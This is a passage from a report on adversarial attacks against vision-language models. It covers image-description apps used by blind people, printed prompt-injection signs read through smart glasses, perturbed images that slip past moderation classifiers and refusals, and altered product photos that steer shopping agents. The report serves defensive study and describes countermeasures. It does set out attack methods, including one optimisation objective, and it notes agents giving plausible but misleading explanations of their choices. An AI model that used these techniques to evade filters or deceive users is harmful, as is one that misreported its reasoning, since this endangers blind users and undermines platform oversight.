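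The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had several ways to check an app's descriptions. Some recognised cans by the sound they made when shaken, or a shirt by its material. When an app described a package as a possible ice pop, one participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, rang it, and reached the school counsellor. Others asked a sighted person or tried a second app, though two apps could disagree, as when one reported a clock and the other a hat.

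Users also learn which errors to expect. Text recognition often turns "com" into "corn", and they correct this almost without thinking. Attackers can cause errors that don't fit these patterns. Users' expectations can also lead them to doubt a correct description. One teacher doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room because the other schools had none, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

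Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (2026) reports on a University of Maryland study, which found that Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the detail a user needs. Longer answers contain more claims to check, and models tend to rely less on the image towards the end of a long description.

### Altered image files

Pictures on shop pages, in messages and in social feeds are already digital files, so the published attacks on commercial models apply to them fairly directly. The app may resize or compress a picture, but the newer attacks mostly survive ordinary JPEG compression. Nobody has tested these attacks with the instructions and image processing that an accessibility app adds. An app built on an open model would be easier to attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attackers with full access to the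 vision encoder made a model describe a tank as an ambulance, and the same images could work on any product that uses that encoder.

The checks that blind people use on image descriptions are weakest for online images. They can't shake a can shown on a shop page or photograph it from another angle, because they have only the image file.

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace uploads a photograph of a chocolate bar, altered so that a model will not report the hazelnut warning on the label. A blind customer with a nut allergy asks an app what the label says. Current attacks are best at replacing the scene, but that would not help the seller, since a customer who heard about a street market instead of chocolate would probably try again. The attack has to remove one line of small print while leaving the brand and flavour intact.

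Experiments support parts of this scenario. Hu and colleagues made GPT-4o misread text in some images, and O-Attack made commercial models answer most questions about photographs wrongly. But no experiment has made a model omit a chosen warning while reading the rest of a label correctly, so that step is an inference. The attack would also fail if the model told the customer that the small print was illegible, but if it guessed the usual ingredients of such a bar instead, it might leave out the nuts.

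It would be easier for the seller to write false alt text or an incomplete list of ingredients on a page they control than to attack a model. But with an altered photograph, sighted customers and inspectors still see a complete label, and the seller can blame the app.

Harassment in a social feed requires less precision. An attacker could alter an offensive picture so that models describe it as harmless, then post it hoping that a blind person will share it. Targeted attacks can already make a model describe a different scene, and a participant in the Twitter study said she would probably have shared a picture because of an ordinary captioning error, but nobody has tested the two together.

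### Signs and scenes in front of a camera

An attacker who wants to mislead someone wearing camera glasses has to put something in the scene, because they cannot edit the image itself. It must still work when the camera records it from an unknown distance and angle. Changes of 16 brightness levels would probably be lost through printing and changing light, so a printed attack needs a visible patch or readable text.

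*PhysPatch* (2025) developed printable patches to attack models that help drive cars. A patch's success depends on its position, shape and content. NVIDIA's tests also showed that patches are sensitive to placement, but written instructions are less so. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested written instructions on ten models, using both edited images and physical scenes.

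In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to a blind person's situation. They put up printed misleading instructions indoors, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and sent them to 12 models, so they did not test the glasses' own assistant. The attacker knew the kind of place but not the user's exact question. One of the six tasks was to make a model give the wrong direction to an exit, and another was to make it report that the way ahead was safe when there were stairs. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer did not attribute the false information to the sign.

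The table shows success rates for some of the models. The distance columns appear to combine all six tasks. The other columns use well-lit photographs taken within two metres.

| Model | At 1 m | At 2.5 m | Wrong exit direction | Stairs reported as safe | Stairs reported as safe, suspicious text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 67% | 29% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 23% | 88% | 8% |
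| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 30% | 54% | 0% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 23% |

The abstract gives a highest real-world success rate of 60%, apparently because it averages over tasks. The rate for a single task matters more to a person at the top of a staircase. The single-task rates are all multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests 26 tests per task. If so, the 62% rate is uncertain by almost 20 points either way. The models tested now have successors.

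The tables of physical results include no error rates for the same scenes without a sign, but the last column offers a partial substitute by giving the rates after a filter blurred the suspicious writing. With the filter, GPT-4o's error rate on the stairs fell from 62% to 12%, so the writing must have caused most of the errors. On the same task, the attack succeeded in 19% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and in all cases with the 72-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was not safer.

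Distance reduced success more than poor light or a 45-degree angle did. Li and colleagues also tried instructions in Chinese or German, which the wearer might not understand, and fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. An attacker who targets a blind person only needs to hide the sign from passers-by who might take it down.

An attacker could put up a sign at a street crossing, worded to make a model report that it is safe to walk when someone wearing the glasses asks at the kerb. The experiments with stairs show that nearby writing can override a visible hazard in a model's answer. A sign on the far side of the road would be much harder to use than one on a pole beside the pedestrian, because lettering at 10 metres has to be ten times as tall as at 1 metre to take up the same number of pixels. An A4 sheet would have to grow to about two by three metres.

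The rest of the example is inference. Li and colleagues worked in fairly controlled indoor settings, without traffic or a blind person deciding whether to cross. Many blind pedestrians also listen to the traffic and use a cane, a guide dog or an audible signal, so they might notice a wrong answer. Asking a general image describer whether to cross is dangerous even without an attacker, because a description of a moving street is soon out of date. Such a sign would probably be useful only to someone who wanted to hurt a stranger.

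### Second descriptions, stated doubt and sighted help

Some blind people already run the same image through several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on this habit by presenting descriptions from several models together, so that users can spot contradictions that indicate a possible error. This offers limited protection against altered images, because the best attacks often fool several models with the same image.

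When an attack uses a sign, comparing answers from different models may expose it, depending on the models. The attack on the stairs succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o and 62% on Claude Sonnet 4. If both models were tested on the same photographs, they both gave the false answer for at least 23% of them. Gemini 3 Flash never gave it, so including that model in the comparison would have exposed every false report about the stairs, though it often gave the wrong direction to an exit. Users can't easily choose such a combination, because an app may not state which model it uses, and two apps may use the same one. In a real scene, they can also take another picture from further away, which made the attack less likely to work on most models.

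The blurring filter in the table runs before the model receives the picture. It finds text in the picture, has a language model rate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the highest-rated pieces. Li and colleagues call it a prototype. Reading text is one of the main things blind users want from these apps, so a mistake by such a filter could be serious. It might blur a genuine warning, because warnings also tell people what to do.

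Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study disagreed about whether software should state its confidence. One wanted a percentage for documents, to know when to find a human reader. Another objected that the software has no original to compare its output with, and a third was too busy to care why an answer was wrong. The second participant's objection is especially strong under attack, because the model's confidence would be based on the same corrupted image vectors as its answer, and could well be high even if the answer is wrong.

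Questioning the model's answer has the same weakness. When Be My AI described a participant's white cane as a hiking pole, the participant asked whether it might be a white cane, and the app repeated the mistake. The app apologised for the wrong extension number, but only because the user had already found the error by telephone.

Asking a sighted helper avoids the problem because perturbations made for models barely change what a person sees. A volunteer who looked at the chocolate bar would read the hazelnut warning, and a friend on a video call from the glasses would see both the stairs and the strange sign. But calls take time, and paid services cost money. Helpers may also see private information. One participant asked a parent where to point the camera so that the app could read a bill without exposing the account number. Participants therefore tended to save such help for important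 matters, or for answers that seemed wrong. A successful attack may produce an answer that seems right, so it is safer to ask a person about allergens, medicines and road crossings even when the description sounds plausible.

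## Content moderation and software agents

In content moderation and software agents, a program acts on the model's answer, often before anyone has read it. The program may publish or remove a picture, place an order or run a command. Blind users, by contrast, hear the model's description, and some question it.

### How platforms check pictures

Large platforms usually combine several moderation methods. Hash matching compares a fingerprint of each uploaded picture with the fingerprints of known illegal ones. It still works after small changes such as compression, but it cannot identify a new picture. Classifiers trained on labelled examples estimate how likely a picture is to show nudity, violence or other forbidden content. Human reviewers handle doubtful cases, reports from users and appeals.

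An MLLM can take over some of the work of the classifiers or the reviewers. A platform can give it the rules in plain language, change them without training a new model, and have it consider a picture together with its caption. Since 2024 OpenAI has offered developers a moderation model, based on GPT-4o, that accepts images. In 2025 Google released ShieldGemma 2 and Meta released Llama Guard 4, both open models for the same task. These releases don't show how many uploads platforms check with the models or what platforms do with the answers. This matters because an error does much more damage if the model's approval is enough to publish a picture than if a person will look at it anyway.

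Image generators need moderation too, because users can ask them for forbidden pictures or edits. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) treat a model's decision to accept or refuse such a request as part of the platform's moderation. They report that X tightened its rules for editing pictures of women after users generated millions of sexual deepfakes in late 2025 with Grok, the platform's chatbot.

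### Unsafe pictures that pass as safe

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on UnsafeBench, a collection of real and AI-generated images for evaluating safety classifiers. They asked two commercial models whether each image contained a specified kind of unsafe content. The table shows how often the models recognised unsafe images, averaged over four categories: illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content.

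| Model | Detected, unaltered images | Detected, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

After the attack, at least about 88% of the images that GPT-5.5 had recognised as unsafe were classified as safe, and at least about 98% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models supported these classifications with harmless descriptions of violent pictures, such as people walking near a wall or a decorated kitchen.

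The attack worked better on UnsafeBench than caption studies had suggested it would. Descriptions of attacked images often keep traces of the original, which seemed likely to reveal a forbidden image, but these traces seldom mattered. One reason may be that the attacker does not need a particular false description, since any harmless one has the same result.

Nie and colleagues tested general-purpose models with a prompt, not a platform's full system, which can also match image fingerprints, run its own classifiers, check the account's history and act on user reports. Even without an attack, GPT-5.5 missed about 24% of the unsafe images and Claude Opus 4.8 missed about 34%. Some of these misses may involve debatable benchmark labels, because people differ about what counts as shocking.

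Dedicated classifiers may not catch what an MLLM misses. Zhang and colleagues made 100 altered versions of ten explicit pictures, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual one. Two commercial nudity detectors had flagged the originals with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%, but both classified the altered versions as neutral, with average confidences above 90%. Three image generators had refused to edit any of the originals but accepted 82% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview), 92% (Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro) and 94% (GPT-5.4 Image 2) of the altered versions. Their output still showed the explicit content.

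The hundred images tested were versions of only ten pictures, so the tests were not independent, and neither detector is a large platform's system. However, Zhang and colleagues chose a basic attack to find out how little skill an attacker needs, so a newer method would presumably do at least as well.

### Why moderation suits an attacker

Someone who alters a banned image to get it past a filter usually also uploads it, benefits if it stays online, and sees whether the attempt worked. They also know roughly what question the filter will be given about the image.

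The attacker also has a good reason to alter pixels, since the content must get past the filter but remain recognisable to its audience. Small perturbations allow this, and they do not have to be invisible. People who want to see a forbidden picture will put up with some noise, as viewers of pirated boxing matches do, so the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 does not limit this attacker.

Repeated attempts matter more than the success rate of a single one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

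1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues regard their own success rates as lower bounds for this reason. In practice, attempts are not independent, because some pictures are harder to disguise than others. A platform can also suspend accounts after a few violations or delay its verdicts, as Facebook does with spam.

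Uploaders may still prefer to crop a picture or cover part of it if that gets past the filter.

### Harmless pictures removed by mistake

A filter can also make the opposite error and remove a harmless picture. Nie and colleagues did not measure this, because they counted only unsafe images that passed as safe. An attacker could probably cause this error, since targeted attacks can already make models describe a harmless photograph as a different scene of the attacker's choice. But no published moderation test appears to have tried it.

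Fewer people would gain from such an attack, because nobody can alter a file that someone else has already posted. But an attacker could circulate an altered copy of a campaign poster or a protest photograph and wait for supporters to share it. The filter might then remove their posts and penalise their accounts, even though the picture breaks no rule.

Zhang and colleagues altered eight news photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, so that models would judge them to be fake. They asked six models about each photograph five times. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in 100% of its answers, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. A platform that relied on these answers to remove fabricated news would have removed genuine pictures. The results table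 gives no rates for the unaltered photographs, so it does not show how often the models would have doubted them anyway.

### How an agent acts on a false description

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and ordering a product. Many agents operate a computer by taking screenshots. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, describe such an agent as three parts. A screen parser g lists the buttons, texts and pictures in the screenshot s. An MLLM f receives the user's request p, the screenshot and this list, and writes the next action as text. A third part, a, carries it out:

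action = a( f( p, s, g(s) ) )

The third part executes any valid command without checking whether it serves the user, so a misreading of the screenshot can cause a real click. The agent also keeps a record of its earlier steps, and a false description in that record can affect later decisions even after the image is no longer on the screen.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures how often altered images can manipulate software agents. It adds 200 attacks to VisualWebArena, a test environment with working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified advertising site. The attacker is an ordinary seller or forum user who can change one of their own pictures by at most 16 brightness levels. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page. In some tasks the attacker tries to mislead the agent about a product, such as its colour or material.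 In others the attacker tries to make the agent add the product to the shopping cart or post a comment.

Some agents use a separate, smaller model to caption the pictures on a page. If the captioner's weights are open, the attacker can compute the perturbation directly on it. For other cases, Wu and colleagues computed the perturbation on four CLIP encoders and relied on it also working against the target model. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-4o.

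| Who writes the captions | Attack computed on | Captions with the attacker's content | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | The captioner itself | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | CLIP encoders | 38% | 19% |
| Nobody | CLIP encoders | no captions | 10% |

With the older GPT-4V, the attack on the captioner achieved its goal in 67% of tasks. Only the bottom two rows of the table show black-box attacks.

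About a third of the false captions from the open captioner led to the action the attacker wanted, compared with half of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a perturbation made for the open captioner does not mislead GPT-4o, which can still recognise the product in the screenshot and reject the caption. GPT-4o is less likely to detect the error from the screenshot when it has written the false caption itself.

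The attack rarely worked without captions, partly because the altered picture was small. In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues enlarged the picture from 128 pixels in a 2,048-pixel screenshot to 256 pixels in a 512-pixel one. The success rate rose from 13% to 38% when the page also contained text about the original picture, and from 29% to 55% when it did not. Phone shopping apps, which show large pictures with little text, may therefore be easier to attack than ordinary web pages.

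These rates apply only to agents that have already reached the page with the altered picture, and to tasks that an agent had solved without an attack. In real use, many agents would never open the attacker's page. The models and the attack on CLIP are also old, and the attack predates M-Attack and O-Attack. Repeating the test today could produce higher or lower rates. Typing instructions into the product description succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4o, more often than either black-box image attack, which supports the view that most attackers would start with text.

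Adding a second model to check the agent's work helped only if the attack did not reach the checker. Wu and colleagues tested two such arrangements with GPT-4o and the open captioner. In one, an evaluator reviews the finished attempt and can make the agent try again. In the other, the agent proposes several actions and a second model scores them.

| Agent | Checker receives the correct caption | Checker receives the false caption |
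|---|---|---|
| No checker | 31% (same agent) | 31% (same agent) |
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Scoring of several actions | 26% | 38% |

A checker that received the false caption accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones, so agents with this checker did worse than the agent without one. Even when only the checker received the false caption, the attacker achieved their goal in 8% of tasks.

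### Pictures that make an agent run a command

Aichberger and colleagues optimised part of the screen so that the model would write out a malicious command word for word, a more ambitious goal than making the agent misjudge a picture. One command filled the computer's memory, and another opened a pornographic website. The altered area, about a seventh of the screenshot, was either in the desktop background or in a social media post. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open family of models whose weights the attackers had.

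A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. It also worked in 31% to 100% of runs with other requests, but never on a different screen. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch on 12 requests and 12 screens. On new requests and screens, these patches always worked if the model generated the most likely token at every step, and worked in 75% to 90% of runs if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. They worked in 24% to 98% of runs when the researchers switched to a screen parser that they had not used in the attack.

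A patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three in more than 90% of runs but failed on a fourth. Aichberger and colleagues compare this result to the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues, which had failed in the same way. Getting a model to produce a long, exact command, like jailbreaking it, depends on how that particular language model responds to the image.

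They argue that the threat is serious anyway, because if hundreds of millions of people used agents, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This estimate applies only to people who come across the patch and whose agents use a model the attacker optimised it against. The attack as tested does not reach agents based on closed commercial models.

### How one false description changes a purchase

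A seller can get an agent to choose a certain product by altering the product's photograph, without making the agent write a malicious command. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest stainless-steel kettle in a shop whose listings do not mention the material. The agent describes each photograph, discards the kettles that are not steel and orders the cheapest of the rest. If the seller of a grey plastic kettle has altered its photograph so that models describe it as steel, the agent could order that kettle when it has the lowest price.

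| Kettle | Price | Actual material | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $46 | Steel | Steel |
| B | $38 | Steel | Steel |
| C | $24 | Plastic | Steel |

The attack makes the agent order C for $24 instead of discarding it and ordering B for $38. The agent compares the prices correctly and follows the user's instructions, but it relies on false information from the first step. As with the chocolate bar, the seller has written nothing false, and Zhang and colleagues stress that an altered product picture would look routine to someone who inspected it later.

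The kettle example is invented, but false materials were among the goals in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Other researchers have made agents pick an overpriced product. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, built 200 scenarios modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with a cheap and an expensive item, and told agents to buy the cheapest. Their attack, PriceBlind, changes the photograph v of the expensive item by at most 8/255. In simplified form it solves

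minimise −log P(click on the expensive item) + λ · [ 1 − cos(f(v + δ), c) + β · cos(f(v + δ), f(v)) ]

where c is the average vector of 500 cheap products. The first term makes the surrogate models more likely to click on the expensive item. The terms in brackets move the photograph's vector towards those of cheap products and away from its original position. In tests with access to the model's weights, the first term alone succeeded in 45% of scenarios, the bracketed terms alone in 39% and the whole objective in 82%.

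For the black-box test, Qian and Kang computed the images on two open MLLMs and used them on three commercial models. The table shows how often each model chose the expensive item.

| Model | No attack | "Best Deal" label | Fake pop-up | PriceBlind, one surrogate | PriceBlind, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 19% | 22% | 13% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 15% | 20% | 11% | 39% |
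| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 13% | 18% | 9% | 35% |

With two surrogates, the perturbation worked better than the visible tricks, though "Best Deal" is a mild text attack compared with a direct instruction. The transfer is surprising because the first term targets exact output, as the malicious commands did. Perhaps the transfer comes mainly from the bracketed terms, which change how an encoder represents the product, but Qian and Kang did not test the terms separately on commercial models.

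The set-up favours the attacker, who knows the screen layout, including the product's position. The model also makes a single choice between two items instead of working through a whole purchase. All three commercial models have successors. Qian and Kang describe the test as a controlled benchmark and make no claim about live shops.

They also read the agents' written reasoning from successful attacks. In 45% of the cases they inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but called the item a basic model or better value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it assigned a neighbouring product's price to the item. These explanations may not reflect what caused the choice, but they would sound plausible to a user who skimmed them.

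A wrong choice is harder to recognise when every product meets the user's conditions. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) studies this in a web shop that shows five products of the requested category and no prices. An agent choosing at random would pick the attacker's product 20% of the time, so only a higher rate is evidence of an attack. The attackers had access to the weights of the four open models they tested. *TRAP* (2025) assumes a black-box attacker who can change only their own picture among those an agent chooses from. Zhang and colleagues give a single example with a commercial model, which recommended the attacker's watch out of three because its style and build looked "more premium".

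### Checks that do not depend on the picture

A platform receives too many uploads for people to approve each one, but reviewers can check a sample of the pictures that the filter has passed. If 0.2% of those pictures are unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 20 of them, which lets the platform estimate how much the filter misses. But if reviewers check one picture in a thousand, any particular altered picture has a 99.9% chance of escaping review. Checking every picture that reaches a certain number of views helps more, because an attacker then cannot show a picture to a large audience without a reviewer seeing it. This check does not cover private messages and small groups.

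Once a reviewer has found an altered picture, the platform can add its fingerprint to the hash database and block further copies. Small perturbations should not change the fingerprint much, though Zhang and colleagues cite attacks designed to defeat fingerprint matching too.

Appeals correct only wrongful removals, because nobody appeals when a forbidden picture stays online. They work against an attack only if a person looks at the picture, since a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and bars them from relying on software alone.

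An agent usually works for one person, who can approve the few steps that matter, such as paying or sending a file. If the agent has mistaken a plastic kettle for a steel one, the summary it writes for the confirmation screen will list a steel kettle for $24. A sighted user might notice the plastic if the screen shows the seller's photograph. Frequent requests for approval would probably lead people to click without reading, so designers should reserve them for actions that are costly or hard to undo. The calendar demonstration by Trail of Bits worked only because the agent could act without the user's approval.

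Searching the web for an image is a poor substitute for asking the user about it. When Zhang and colleagues submitted an altered photograph of Donald Trump to Google's reverse image search, it returned results about Elon Musk. An agent that checked an image this way could therefore get results that appear to confirm its mistake.

Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so the altered picture cannot influence it. It could stop a command to fill the computer's memory during a shopping task, but not an order for kettle C, because a shopping agent might be expected to place such an order. Ordinary code can prevent some wrong purchases by comparing the prices in the page's data, but it cannot determine a product's material when only a photograph shows it. Qian and Kang report that verifying the choice before the agent acts,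 combined with using encoders trained to withstand perturbations, cut PriceBlind's success rate to below 10% but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered pages.

Limited permissions reduce the damage even if every check fails. An agent that can spend at most $50 and has no access to the user's files cannot lose more than $50 on an order or send a private document to a stranger. NVIDIA recommends controls outside the model. But a spending limit does not help when the attacker is a seller whose $40 product meets all of the user's conditions. The user approves a reasonable purchase and loses only the chance of a better one, while the seller gains a little from every agent the picture misleads.
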